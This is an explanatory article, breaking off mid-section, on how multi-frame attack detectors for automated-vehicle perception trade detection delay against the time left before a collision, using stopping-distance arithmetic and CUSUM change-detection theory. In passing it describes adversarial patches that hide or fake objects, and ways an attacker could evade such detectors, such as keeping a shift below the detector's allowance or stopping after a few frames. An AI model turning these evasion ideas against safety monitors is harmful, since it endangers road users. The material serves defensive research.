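# Detection delay versus time to collision in multi-frame attack detection

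## How a driving system confirms a hazard and how much time it has

Multi-frame attack detection protects the perception of an automated vehicle against deliberate deception. A printed patch on a road sign, or a laser aimed at a sensor, can make the driving software miss a real object or report one that isn't there. An attack detector is a separate program that checks the inputs and outputs of the perception software, frame after frame, and raises an alarm when they look wrong. Several suspicious frames in a row are much better evidence of an attack than one, because glare, rain or a passing truck can also upset perception for a frame or two. But the car keeps moving while the detector collects those frames. At 100 km/h and 30 frames per second, it travels 0.93 m from one frame to the next.

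The number of frames a detector can take to identify an attack depends on how the driving software turns images into braking and on the vehicle's stopping distance.

### From camera frame to brakes

Take a stalled car in the lane ahead. A camera running at 30 frames per second captures an image every 33 milliseconds (ms), so up to 33 ms can pass before the stalled car appears in any image at all. An object detector, usually a neural network, then draws a box around the car and labels it. A tracker links the boxes from successive frames into one trajectory and estimates the object's position and speed. A prediction module extrapolates the trajectory, a planner chooses a path and speed for the vehicle, and a controller turns the plan into brake pressure. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks, take this modular chain as the standard design. (Newer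 end-to-end systems replace much of the chain with one network, and the survey leaves them out.)

He and Shi (2025), in *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured delay on a full-size vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving stack. The average time from sensor data to driving decision was 522 ms: 91 ms for preprocessing, 31 ms for working out the vehicle's own position, 281 ms for perception and 119 ms for planning. Most of that total, 369 ms, was spent passing messages between software modules rather than on computation. In the slowest 1% of cases, the whole process took more than a second. These figures exclude capturing the image and applying the brakes, so the real delay is longer. He and Shi estimate that a faster message system would reduce the average to 290 ms, though they installed it in only one module and projected the rest.

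The neural networks are often among the fast parts of a driving system. *aUToTrack* (2019), a detection and tracking system for a driving competition, needed 18 ms for its image detector on a graphics card and 10 ms for its tracker. In the driving loop of *Beyond Planning* (2026), which repeats every 50 ms, perception takes about 16 ms. *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026) gives a whole-system latency of 277 ms for a driverless race car, compared with 600 to 700 ms for typical human drivers. The calculations below therefore use 0.3 s, a fair, slightly optimistic latency for a well-built system. General-purpose AI models are much slower. *DrivingBench* (2026) put vision-language models in control of a real Toyota Corolla, and their median times to issue a motion command ranged from 4.9 to 22.2 s.

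### Track confirmation and track deletion

Engineers deliberately build a different kind of delay into the tracker. Object detectors make mistakes in individual frames, and a vehicle that braked for each one would be undriveable. The tracker therefore accepts an object only after the detector has found it in enough frames, a rule called track confirmation. Under a similar rule, called track deletion, it drops an object only after the detector has failed to find it for long enough.

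Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, describe the usual mechanism. For each track, a Kalman filter (an algorithm that combines a model of motion with new measurements) predicts where the object's box should be in the next frame. The tracker then pairs the predicted boxes with newly detected ones, mostly by how far they overlap. It creates a track for a new object once the detector has found the object in *H* consecutive frames, the "hit count". It deletes an existing track after *R* frames without a matching box, the "reserved age". Jia and colleagues cite recommended settings of 0.2 s for confirmation and 2 s for deletion, or 6 and 60 frames at 30 frames per second.

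A hypothetical example shows why this works. Suppose a detector falsely detects an object at a given spot in 1% of frames, independently from one frame to the next. The probability of six false detections in a row is then one in a trillion. Suppose it also misses a real object in 10% of frames. A tracker that deleted tracks at the first miss would lose the object about three times a second, while 60 misses in a row would practically never happen. The drawback is that the vehicle waits 0.2 s before reacting to a real obstacle and can keep reacting for up to 2 s to one that has gone.

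Real errors aren't independent. A reflection that causes an error in one frame will probably cause the same error in the next, so the true gain is smaller than these numbers. An adversarial patch is the extreme case, since its designer wants the same error in every frame.

Confirmation and deletion settings differ a good deal between systems. The tracker in *Event-RGB Adaptive Tracking for Nighttime Highway Perception* (2026) confirms an object after 0.5 s and at least five matched detections. It deletes a confirmed track after 0.5 s without a match and a tentative one after 0.2 s. *aUToTrack* is stricter with tentative tracks, deleting them after one missed frame, and deletes confirmed tracks after five. Jia and colleagues say that real deployments tend to use smaller values than the recommended ones. All of these settings add delay to reduce errors. They are meant to filter out detector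 noise, and nobody derived them with an adversary in mind.

### Hiding, creation and false alarms

A hiding attack makes the system miss a real object, and a creation attack makes it detect an object that is not there. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) demonstrated both with stop signs. A poster or stickers on a real sign made a detector miss it, and other, inconspicuous stickers made the detector report signs that did not exist. *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) covered cars, people and traffic lights as well as stop signs, and measured success as the share of video frames in which the attack fooled the detector.

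That measure leaves out the tracker, which can matter more than the share itself. Consider a hiding attack that works in 90% of frames against a car that the system is already tracking. With a 60-frame deletion rule, the one frame in ten that gets through is normally enough to keep the track alive. If the same attack works from the moment the car comes into view, there is no track to delete, and the occasional detection will rarely add up to a confirmed one. A creation attack has to clear the shorter hurdle of confirmation, after which the phantom persists for the whole deletion period even if the attack stops. (Some attacks exploit the matching step and need only a few frames.)

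The imbalance is larger still in some commercial products. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) found that cars on the US market commonly memorise a traffic sign once they detect it and keep it in memory until they have passed it. A hiding attack must therefore succeed whenever the sign could be detected, while a creation attack needs to succeed only once. In tests of published hiding attacks on four vehicle models, 28 of 30 combinations of attack, sign and vehicle had no effect. This memory applies to signs, which don't move, and a tracker can't retain a pedestrian in the same way.

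An attack detector can raise a false alarm, when there is no attack, or detect a real attack late. The mean time to false alarm is the average time a detector runs without an attack before it raises an alarm. Detection delay is the time, or number of frames, from the start of an attack to the alarm. A detector that classifies each frame separately at 30 frames per second makes 108,000 decisions an hour. If one in 10,000 is wrong, the detector raises a false alarm every five or six minutes. Methods that add up evidence over frames, such as CUSUM (the cumulative sum test), make false alarms less frequent but increase detection delay.

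### The time budget

Time to collision is the time until impact if speed and course don't change. For a stationary obstacle, it is distance divided by speed. It overstates the time available for a decision because the vehicle also needs time to brake.

The time budget corrects for this: it is the time left for a detector to decide before full braking must begin if the vehicle is to stop short of the hazard. Let *d* be the distance at which the obstacle is first visible, *v* the speed, *t* the latency of the driving system and *a* the braking deceleration. While the detector deliberates for a time *τ*, the vehicle covers *vτ*. While the decision travels through the system to the brakes, it covers a further *vt*. Braking from *v* to a standstill takes *v*²/2*a*. The three distances together must not exceed *d*, so the longest permissible *τ* is

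$$\tau_{\max} = \frac{d - v t - v^2/2a}{v} = \frac{d}{v} - t - \frac{v}{2a}$$

In the right-hand form, the budget equals the time to collision minus the latency and minus a braking term proportional to speed.

With *t* = 0.3 s and *a* = 7 m/s² (hard braking on a dry road), a car at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) travels 4.2 m during the latency and 13.8 m while braking. If the obstacle is first visible at 40 m, that leaves 22 m, or about 1.6 s, which is 47 whole frames at 30 frames per second. At 100 km/h (27.8 m/s), the car travels 8.3 m during the latency and 55.1 m while braking. If the obstacle is first visible at 80 m, that leaves 16.6 m, or about 0.6 s, which is 17 whole frames.

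Both cases start from the same time to collision, 2.88 s, but the faster car has little more than a third of the slower car's budget, entirely because of the braking term. At about 113 km/h, with the sight distance still 80 m, the budget reaches zero and the vehicle must brake on the first frame.

The time budget is also sensitive to its inputs. The table changes one assumption at a time, using the delays He and Shi measured and a gentler braking limit.

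| Assumptions | 50 km/h, obstacle at 40 m | 100 km/h, obstacle at 80 m |
|---|---|---|
| *t* = 0.3 s, *a* = 7 m/s² | 1.59 s (47 frames) | 0.60 s (17 frames) |
| *t* = 0.52 s, the average of He and Shi | 1.37 s (40 frames) | 0.37 s (11 frames) |
| *t* = 1.04 s, their slowest 1% | 0.85 s (25 frames) | none |
| *t* = 0.3 s, *a* = 5 m/s² | 1.19 s (35 frames) | none |

If the attack detector works on confirmed tracks, confirming a track uses up some of the time available before collision. Using six of the 47 frames in the slower case is tolerable, but the half-second rule of the nighttime tracker above would use 15 of the 17 frames in the faster case. The number of frames also depends on the sensor. He and Shi's vehicle had cameras that ran at 42 to 120 frames per second, but its lidar (a laser scanner) made 10 sweeps per second. A detector that relied on the lidar would get 15 sweeps in the slower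 case and 5 in the faster one.

The formula assumes a stationary obstacle, a straight path and brakes that act immediately. It ignores steering around the hazard, which sometimes needs less room. In a creation attack, *d* is the apparent distance to the phantom, and the time budget is how long the detector has to prevent an unnecessary emergency stop. In a hiding attack, the system does not detect the obstacle, so it may have no value of *d* to use.

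### How engineers set latency limits

Engineers used this kind of calculation for ordinary driving before anyone applied it to attack detection. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) also splits stopping distance into reaction distance and braking distance for a car approaching a stop sign, and notes that an attack can lengthen the reaction distance. A driver with a one-second reaction time needs about 26 m to stop from 30 mph on dry asphalt.

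The most detailed treatment is a model by Hsiao, Hari and colleagues (2022), in *Zhuyi*, which turns the question around. The time budget takes the latency as given and yields the time for deliberation. Zhuyi takes the number of confirmation frames as given and yields the longest latency per frame that still avoids a collision. Its reaction time is

$$t_r = l + K\,(l - l_0)$$

where *l* is the latency under test, *l*₀ the system's current latency and *K* the number of frames needed to confirm an object, which Hsiao and colleagues set to 5. The procedure starts from a generous latency of, say, one second and computes how far the vehicle travels during *t*ᵣ and the hard braking that follows. If it would hit the other road user, the procedure shortens *l* by 33 ms and tries again. The inverse of the answer is the lowest safe frame rate for that camera.

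With *K* = 5, every extra millisecond of latency per frame adds six milliseconds of reaction time, because a rule that waits for several frames multiplies any slowness in the pipeline. Oddly, the confirmation term is zero when *l* equals *l*₀, so the model includes only the delay from running slower than at present, and not the time that five frames of confirmation take at the normal rate.

Hsiao and colleagues tested the model in nine simulated scenarios with NVIDIA's driving software. In the hardest, a car ahead swerved out of the lane at 40 mph to reveal a stationary obstacle, and avoiding a crash required about 6 frames per second. In five of the nine, less than one frame per second was enough. Added up over three cameras, the frame rate required by the model never exceeded 36% of what a fixed rate of 30 frames per second would deliver. This helps an attack detector a little, because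 the camera supplies more frames than driving requires. But neighbouring frames are so similar that five times as many frames would provide less than five times as much evidence.

Zhuyi also includes safety margins that the worked cases above lack. It counts only 90% of the available gap and assumes braking at 4.9 m/s² unless the car is already braking hard. With these values, the car at 100 km/h has 72 m of usable gap but needs 79 m just to brake, so even zero latency would be too long.

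Other limits are of a similar size. *COLA* (2023) derives a limit of 411 ms for a car following 10 m behind another at 35 km/h when the leader suddenly brakes, and 622 ms at 20 km/h. Autoware's average of 522 ms exceeds the first limit. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), on automated lane keeping, defines an imminent collision risk as a situation in which braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot prevent a collision. The regulation's 2021 text, in the copy at the legal database Lexploria, requires the system to avoid a vehicle that cuts in only if that vehicle's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 s, or 21 full frames at 30 frames per second.

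*Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) added artificial delay to a driving network. With delays of up to 100 ms, the network completed over 90% of its routes. Collisions rose sharply at 150 ms, and at 200 ms they occurred in 83 to 100% of runs. The delay held up every command, including routine steering, so the result doesn't measure how long a vehicle can take to judge one obstacle. It does suggest that an attack detector must not hold back images until it reaches a decision, because waiting for five frames would exceed the delay at which collisions rose sharply. The detector has to run alongside the control loop and interrupt it when necessary.

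### Wait for more frames, or act now?

A fatal crash in 2018 illustrates this choice, although no attacker was involved. An automated Uber test vehicle struck a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the sequence from the vehicle's data. The system first detected her 5.6 s before impact, when the vehicle was travelling at 44 mph. With *t* = 0.3 s and Uber's braking limit of 7 m/s², the time budget at that point was almost 4 s, well over 100 frames at 30 per second. During that time, the system kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. At each change it discarded her tracking history, including the evidence that she was crossing.

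The system recognised an emergency 1.2 s before impact. By then the vehicle needed about 27 m to stop at the permitted deceleration and had at most 23 m. The software then withheld braking for one second, a period called "action suppression", while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. Uber told investigators that it had added this pause out of concern that false alarms would cause needless extreme manoeuvres. The pause did not itself cause the collision, since braking within the limit could no longer have prevented it, but slowing down during that second would have made the impact less severe.

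Uber's software also limited the build-up of braking to 5 m/s³, so full deceleration took 1.4 s to reach. In the worked cases, such a ramp would use up nearly 0.7 s of the available time. This would reduce the budget at 50 km/h from 47 frames to 27 and leave no frames at 100 km/h.

When its evidence is inconclusive, an attack detector must decide at every frame whether to wait for more frames or act now. There are four views on what it should do. The first is that it should wait, provided it adds up its evidence as efficiently as statistics allows. Critics object that an attack can do its damage and end before the detector has enough evidence. Others would tie the alarm threshold to the time to collision, so that the detector needs less evidence to raise an alarm as the obstacle gets closer. The fourth view is that the vehicle should respond mildly to weak evidence, for instance by easing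 off the accelerator, and decide later whether there is an attack.

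## The case for accumulating evidence over many frames

Suppose a detector judges each frame on its own, and its designers will accept one false alarm per 1,000 hours of driving. At 30 frames per second, that allows one false alarm in 108 million frames. Some normal frames in a sample that large will be very unusual, and the alarm threshold has to lie beyond nearly all of them, so few attacked frames will reach it.

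Suppose an attack detector reduces each frame to one score, such as the mismatch between where the tracker predicted an object would be and where the object detector found it. In normal driving, the score follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an attack raises the mean to 1. A single-frame detector needs a threshold of about 5.6 to keep to one false alarm per 1,000 hours. Only about two in a million attacked frames exceed that threshold, so the detector would take five hours on average to detect an attack present in every frame. A detector that adds up the same scores efficiently takes about 37 frames, or 1.2 s.

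Adding up scores over many frames helps because the attack persists while random noise partly cancels out. Over 36 frames, this attack raises the total score by 36, while noise typically moves it by only 6 (the square root of 36). Track confirmation uses the same effect crudely, because it gives every detection the same weight and resets the count to zero after a single miss. Quickest change detection, a branch of statistics, provides the best ways to add up the scores.

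### The CUSUM test

*Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) sets out the standard problem. A detector receives a series of observations, here one score per frame. Up to some unknown frame, the scores come from a distribution *f*₀ that describes normal driving. From then on, they come from *f*₁, which describes driving under attack. After every frame, the detector uses only the scores so far to decide whether to raise the alarm or wait for another frame. The aim is the shortest detection delay for a given mean time to false alarm.

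The evidence from each frame is measured by the log-likelihood ratio, ln(*f*₁(*x*)/*f*₀(*x*)), which is positive when a score *x* is more typical of an attack than of normal driving. In the example it equals *x* − 0.5, so a score of 1.2 counts 0.7 in favour of "attack" and a score of 0.1 counts 0.4 against. Its average per frame is −0.5 in normal driving and +0.5 under attack, and the average under attack is called the evidence per frame, *D*. For a Gaussian score with standard deviation 1 whose mean shifts by *μ*, *D* = *μ*²/2.

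CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for industrial quality control, keeps a running total *W* of this evidence and never lets it fall below zero:

$$W_n = \max\left(0,\; W_{n-1} + \ln\frac{f_1(x_n)}{f_0(x_n)}\right), \qquad W_0 = 0$$

It raises the alarm when *W* reaches a threshold *b*. In this short example run with invented scores, the attack begins at frame 6.

| Frame | Driving | Score | Log-likelihood ratio | *W* |
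|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | normal | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | normal | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 3 | normal | 1.2 | +0.7 | 0.7 |
| 4 | normal | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| 5 | normal | −0.6 | −1.1 | 0 |
| 6 | attacked | 1.6 | +1.1 | 1.1 |
| 7 | attacked | −0.1 | −0.6 | 0.5 |
| 8 | attacked | 1.9 | +1.4 | 1.9 |
| 9 | attacked | 0.4 | −0.1 | 1.8 |
| 10 | attacked | 1.2 | +0.7 | 2.5 |

Frames 3 and 10 have the same score, but in frame 3 it raises the total only briefly, and the increase is gone within two frames, while in frame 10 it adds to a total that is already rising. Frame 7 looks entirely normal and lowers the total slightly without resetting it. At the end, *W* = 2.5 means that the last five scores are about 12 (e^2.5) times as probable under attack as in normal driving. That ratio is still far too low to trigger an alarm if false alarms are to be rare.

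The reset at zero keeps the total within *b* of an alarm. Without it, an hour of normal driving would leave the total at about −54,000, and an attack would need another hour just to bring it back to zero. Veeravalli and Banerjee also interpret *W* as the evidence for an attack that began at whichever past frame makes an attack look most likely, so the rule doesn't require the attack's start time as an input. Once the score is available, each frame takes only one addition and two comparisons.

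Choosing the threshold *b* means trading faster detection against fewer false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, too small to see in a plot of the data. In its sample run, the change came at observation 500, and a threshold of 2 detected it 60 observations later. A threshold of 1 would have detected it sooner, but would also have raised a false alarm at observation 112.

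### What counts as a fast detector

*Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), a review of the statistician T. L. Lai's work, explains that an attack can begin at any frame and no detector is the fastest for every starting frame. One could always detect attacks sooner in one minute of a drive by lowering the threshold for that minute and raising it for the rest. Any claim that a detector is optimal therefore depends on how one combines the delays for different starting frames, and there are three standard ways to do so.

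Albert Shiryaev treated the start of the change as random, assuming that if an attack hasn't begun, there is a fixed small probability that it will begin in the next frame. His detector calculates the probability that the attack has begun, given every frame so far, and raises the alarm when this probability crosses a threshold. No other rule has a shorter average delay for the same probability of a false alarm. But the calculation requires an estimate of how often attacks begin, and nobody has a credible figure for a particular car.

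Gary Lorden dropped the prior probability and used the worst case, which he defined as the average delay for the least favourable starting frame and the least favourable run of normal frames before it. Moshe Pollak used a less pessimistic criterion in *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution*. He kept the least favourable starting frame but averaged over the frames before it, given that they had not already caused an alarm. Both kept the mean time to false alarm at or above a chosen value of *γ* frames.

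Veeravalli and Banerjee describe a result by George Moustakides in which an adversary picks the moment of the change. The delay to minimise is Lorden's if the adversary can see the observations, and Pollak's if the adversary knows only how well the detector performs. Someone who sticks a patch on a road sign and walks away is closer to Pollak's adversary, while someone who follows the car with a laser and can wait for a favourable moment is closer to Lorden's.

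For CUSUM the two delays are equal. The worst case is an attack that starts when *W* is zero, because *W* then has the furthest to rise. An attack in the first frame already meets that condition, so an attacker who can watch the data cannot make the worst-case delay longer.

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, proved that CUSUM is asymptotically optimal by his criterion, meaning that the ratio of its delay to the smallest possible delay approaches 1 as *γ* grows. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, then proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal. Whatever mean time to false alarm the designer chooses, no detector has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM.

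This is less surprising given an older theorem about Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which also adds up log-likelihood ratios and stops when the sum reaches an upper or a lower boundary. As Bartroff and Tartakovsky recount, Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz showed in 1948 that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. CUSUM in effect repeats Wald's test with the lower boundary at zero, starting a new test each time one ends in favour of "normal".

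Pollak's version was harder to solve. His own near-optimal rule uses a relative of CUSUM, the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, which sums the likelihood ratios for all possible starting frames instead of picking the largest. For decades, exact answers existed only for special cases or in the limit of large *γ*. *Pollak's Minimax Quickest Change Detection* (Tajer, 2026) characterises the optimum for every finite *γ* and gives rules that come arbitrarily close to it. These rules use a Shiryaev–Roberts recursion whose weights and threshold can vary over time. The choice among all these rules makes little practical difference for a car, because they have nearly the same delay at false alarm rates as low as one per 1,000 hours.

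In all of these theorems, the adversary chooses only when to attack. The distribution *f*₁ is fixed, and the designer knows it. A real attacker can also choose what the attacked frames look like.

### Why the delay is about ln(*γ*)/*D*

Once an attack begins, *W* rises by *D* per frame on average. It has to rise from zero to *b*, so the detection delay is about *b*/*D* frames. We still need to find how large *b* must be.

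Take normal driving and pick any frame as the supposed start of an attack. Multiply together the likelihood ratios of the frames from there on. In normal data this product has an average of exactly 1, however many frames it includes, because scores that look like an attack are rare in just the proportion that makes them count for more. A non-negative quantity with an average of 1 can't often be large. The probability that the product *ever* reaches e^*b* is at most e^−*b*. CUSUM raises an alarm only when the product from some starting frame reaches e^*b*, and each new frame adds one more possible start. False alarms therefore come no more often than about once in e^*b* frames. Setting e^*b* = *γ* gives *b* = ln(*γ*), and hence

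$$\text{detection delay} \approx \frac{\ln \gamma}{D}$$

No other detector can do much better. After *m* attacked frames, the accumulated evidence is typically about *mD*, which means the data are about e^*mD* times less probable in normal driving than under attack. A detector that reliably raises the alarm on such data will also raise it when normal driving produces them, so its mean time to false alarm is at most roughly e^*mD* frames. For that time to be at least *γ*, *m* must be at least about ln(*γ*)/*D*. Lorden proved this bound for his criterion, and Lai proved it for Pollak's.

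One false alarm per 1,000 hours at 30 frames per second means *γ* = 1.08 × 10⁸ and ln(*γ*) ≈ 18.5. The table gives the resulting delay for several attack strengths. The last column gives the average delay of a single-frame detector with the same mean time to false alarm.

| Shift in mean score | Evidence per frame, *D* | Adding up evidence | Single frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 148 frames (4.9 s) | 62 hours |
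| 1 | 0.5 | 37 frames (1.2 s) | 5 hours |
| 2 | 2 | 9 frames (0.3 s) | 4 minutes |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4 frames (0.14 s) | 8 seconds |

The time budgets worked out earlier were 47 frames for the car at 50 km/h and 17 frames for the one at 100 km/h. The average detection delay fits within both budgets if an attack shifts the score by 2, but only within the slower car's budget if the shift is 1. For the average delay to fit within 17 frames, the shift has to be about 1.5.

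The formula is an approximation that improves as false alarms get rarer. Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated Shiryaev's test for a shift of 1. With a false alarm probability of about 6 in 10,000, the average delay was 18.6 frames, and the corresponding first-order formula gives 14.7. With a probability of about 6 in a million, the delay was 27.6 frames, and the formula gives 23.7. The gap is about four frames in both cases, so it is a smaller fraction of the longer delay. For CUSUM with a threshold of 18.5, the gap is smaller still, since a finer approximation gives about 37 frames, as the formula does. The finer approximation also puts the mean time to false alarm at about six times the required value, so a designer could lower the threshold and save about three frames.

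A more serious limitation is that the delay is an average. With a shift of 1, roughly a fifth of attacks would still be undetected after 47 frames, even though the mean of 37 is well within the budget. Catching 99% of them would take about 75 frames, twice the average. In *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability*, Huang and Veeravalli (2025) replace the average with a measure that suits a car better. Their "latency" is the smallest delay that the detector has at most a chosen probability of exceeding. They derive a lower limit on latency that applies to every detector, and construct detectors whose latency grows at the same rate as that limit as the monitoring period gets longer.

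### Rare false alarms are cheap

The best argument for accumulating evidence is that the delay grows only logarithmically as false alarms become rarer. If a million cars each drive for an hour a day, one false alarm per 1,000 hours means 1,000 false alarms a day across the fleet, which a manufacturer might find intolerable. Cutting that to one a day multiplies *γ* by 1,000 and adds ln(1,000)/*D* = 6.9/*D* frames to the delay. This is 14 frames, or just under half a second, when *D* = 0.5, and between three and four frames when *D* = 2.

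Xie and colleagues plot delay against the logarithm of the mean time to false alarm for CUSUM with a shift of 0.75. The plot is close to a straight line with slope 1/*D*, as the theory predicts.

By the same arithmetic, a designer gains little from tolerating more false alarms and much more from improving the score. Accepting one false alarm an hour instead of one per 1,000 hours would reduce the delay from 37 frames to 23. A better score that raised the shift from 1 to about 1.26 would achieve the same reduction with no extra false alarms, and doubling the shift would cut the delay to a quarter.

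Designers can also discard evidence before it reaches CUSUM. Suppose the detector passes on only a verdict for each frame, "suspicious" if the score is above 0.5 and "normal" otherwise. With a shift of 1, the evidence per frame falls from 0.5 to 0.31, and the delay rises from 37 frames to 60. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) gives the general rule that summarising an observation can never increase *D*, and leaves *D* unchanged only if the likelihood ratio can still be computed from the summary.

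For a vehicle it may be more natural to start from the delay, since physics determines the time budget and the designer can adjust the false alarm rate. Mei (2006), in *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution*, studied this reversed problem of specifying the required delay and minimising the frequency of false alarms. By the same formula, an average delay of *m* frames permits a mean time to false alarm of about e^*mD* frames. With *D* = 0.5, that is about 17 years of continuous driving for a 47-frame budget, but under three minutes for a 17-frame budget.

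So the case for waiting is very strong when there is enough time, but it weakens abruptly when there isn't. A difference of thirty frames, or one second of video, separates a detector that almost never raises a false alarm from one that raises too many to be usable.

### What the formula takes for granted

The derivation assumes that the designer knows both distributions, that frames are independent, and that the attack, once it starts, continues.

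Independence matters because the formula assumes that every frame provides new information, but neighbouring video frames overlap in what they show. Lai showed that the theory still holds if each frame is compared with what the previous frames predict, and *D* is then the long-run average of this conditional evidence. That average may be much smaller than a calculation from single frames suggests. Persistence matters because the theorems put no limit on how long the evidence may take to build up. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) warns that the classical criteria may be unsuitable for a transient change if an alarm raised after the change ends is too late to be useful.

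Manufacturers can record as much normal driving as they like, so knowing *f*₀, the distribution for normal driving, is probably the easiest condition to meet. Veeravalli and Banerjee make this argument for rare changes in general. However, normal driving includes rain, tunnels and low sun, which can bias the scores. Sequential detection averages out random noise but can accumulate a persistent bias. If heavy rain alone raised the mean score in the example from 0 to 0.6, *W* would climb by 0.1 per frame and CUSUM would raise a false alarm in about six seconds.

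The attacked distribution *f*₁ is the hardest to know, because somebody else designs it.

### When nobody knows what the attack will look like

The simplest remedy is to do without *f*₁. A nonparametric CUSUM replaces the log-likelihood ratio with the score minus a fixed allowance *k*, which the designer sets somewhere between the normal and the attacked average:

$$W_n = \max(0,\; W_{n-1} + x_n - k)$$

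With *k* = 0.5 and Gaussian scores, this is exactly the CUSUM for a shift of 1. It takes 12 frames to detect an attack that shifts the score by 2, compared with 9 for a correctly tuned detector, and 74 frames instead of 66 for a shift of 0.75. These losses are modest, but if the shift is 0.5 or less, *W* does not tend to rise, and an attacker who knows *k* can try to keep the shift below it. Such a faint attack might not fool the perception software, however. The designer also loses the guarantee that *b* = ln(*γ*) is high enough, because that guarantee depends on likelihood ratios. The designer must instead set the threshold from recorded driving, and confirming a mean of 1,000 hours between false alarms takes several thousand hours of recordings.

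A robust test uses the likelihood ratio for the least favourable distribution in a class of possible attacks, typically the weakest attack worth detecting. Veeravalli and Banerjee note that it keeps CUSUM's simple recursion. It detects stronger attacks somewhat more slowly than a test designed for them.

The generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) test estimates the attack's strength as frames arrive. For every possible starting frame, it finds the strength that best fits the frames since then, and it raises the alarm when the best of these fits explains the data better than "normal" does by a wide enough margin. Lorden proved that for a broad family of distributions with one unknown parameter, the first-order delay is still ln(*γ*)/*D* for any true strength, the same as if the designer had known it. The main drawback is computation, because the GLR test has no simple recursion and the detector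 has to store past frames and repeat the fit each time a new one arrives. Lai showed that a sliding window of recent frames is enough, provided its length suits the false alarm rate. According to Veeravalli and Banerjee, a robust test can detect attacks of some strengths significantly faster than GLR at moderate false alarm rates.

Detectors with the same first-order delay can still differ in actual delay. The mixture test, a close relative of GLR, averages the likelihood ratio over possible attack strengths instead of picking the best fit, and its delay is easy to calculate. In the running example, with a standard bell curve as the weighting, it takes about 41 frames to detect a shift of 1, compared with 37 when the strength is known, and between 10 and 11 frames to detect a shift of 2, compared with 9. This added delay is small, but it increases with the number of things the designer doesn't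 know. If the detector monitors ten independent scores and the attack shifts only one of them, by 1, the delay rises to about 70 frames.

Adaptive versions of CUSUM avoid most of the computation. *Adaptive Sequential Change Detection using Mixtures of Predictive Distributions* (2026) describes the basic method, which estimates the attack from earlier frames only and uses that estimate in the CUSUM recursion. Some versions restart the estimate whenever *W* returns to zero, so the first few attacked frames mainly serve to estimate the attack and contribute little evidence.

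If the designer has examples of several kinds of attack, a trained classifier can substitute for the unknown distributions. *Classifier-Based Nonparametric Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) applies this to change detection with a fixed list of possible changes, so it can't help with an attack that isn't on the list. When false alarms are rare enough, the method also identifies with high probability which change has occurred. That would be useful to a vehicle, since hiding and creation attacks call for opposite responses.

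Conformal martingales don't assume a distribution of scores for either normal driving or attacks. The detector ranks each new score among all the scores so far and places imaginary bets that the next rank will be unusual. In normal driving, if the order of the frames carries no information, every rank is equally likely and the bets are fair. The detector's capital then doesn't tend to grow, and the probability that it ever multiplies by *γ* is at most 1/*γ*. Under attack, high ranks become common and the capital grows. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) compared such detectors with classical ones at equal false alarm rates. Their mean delays were similar to those of detectors with imprecise knowledge of the two distributions, and not significantly worse than those of the optimal tests.

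Bhattacharyya and Ramdas have since shown that the standard conformal methods can be far slower than that. In one of their examples, the delay of the conformal version of CUSUM grows at least in proportion to the square root of *γ*. For one false alarm per 1,000 hours, √*γ* is about 10,400, while ln(*γ*) is 18.5. The delay grows this way because the capital still carries the bets from before the change, much like the deficit that CUSUM avoids by resetting at zero. They fix this by starting a new set of bets at every frame and combining the results, which brings the first-order delay back to ln(*γ*)/*D*. In simulations of a shift of 1.2, a simplified version of the restarted method was up to about 350 times faster than the original. The simulations limited the probability of ever raising a false alarm, which is a stricter requirement than a long mean time between false alarms. Saha and Ramdas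 (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, reach first-order optimal delay by a different construction, again with both distributions unknown and under suitable assumptions.

These guarantees have conditions that matter in a car. The result of Bhattacharyya and Ramdas holds when the attack comes after the detector has seen many more normal frames than it needs for the detection. Without such a history, the attacked frames soon make up most of what the detector has seen, and they begin to look normal. The full algorithm, as written, also updates every combination of starting frame and betting strategy. After an hour of driving, that would mean 5.8 billion updates for each new frame, so an engineer would have to prune it heavily. Finally, a detector that makes no assumptions about the attack cannot distinguish it from any other lasting change in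 the scores, such as one caused by driving into a tunnel.

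## The case that an attack can end before the evidence is in

CUSUM, which adds up evidence frame by frame, has the shortest worst-case delay against an attack that continues until the alarm, but an attacker can stop sooner. Suppose the alarm threshold is 18.5, which allows one false alarm per 1,000 hours, and each attacked frame adds 2 to the total on average. An attacker who stops after five frames has added about 10, and the total usually falls back to zero without an alarm.

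Short attacks also undermine the best argument for waiting, which is that a few extra frames of delay make false alarms a thousand times rarer when the attack persists. When an attack lasts only five frames, the extra frames contain no attack, so the detector misses attacks that a lower threshold would have caught.

### How much evidence a short attack supplies

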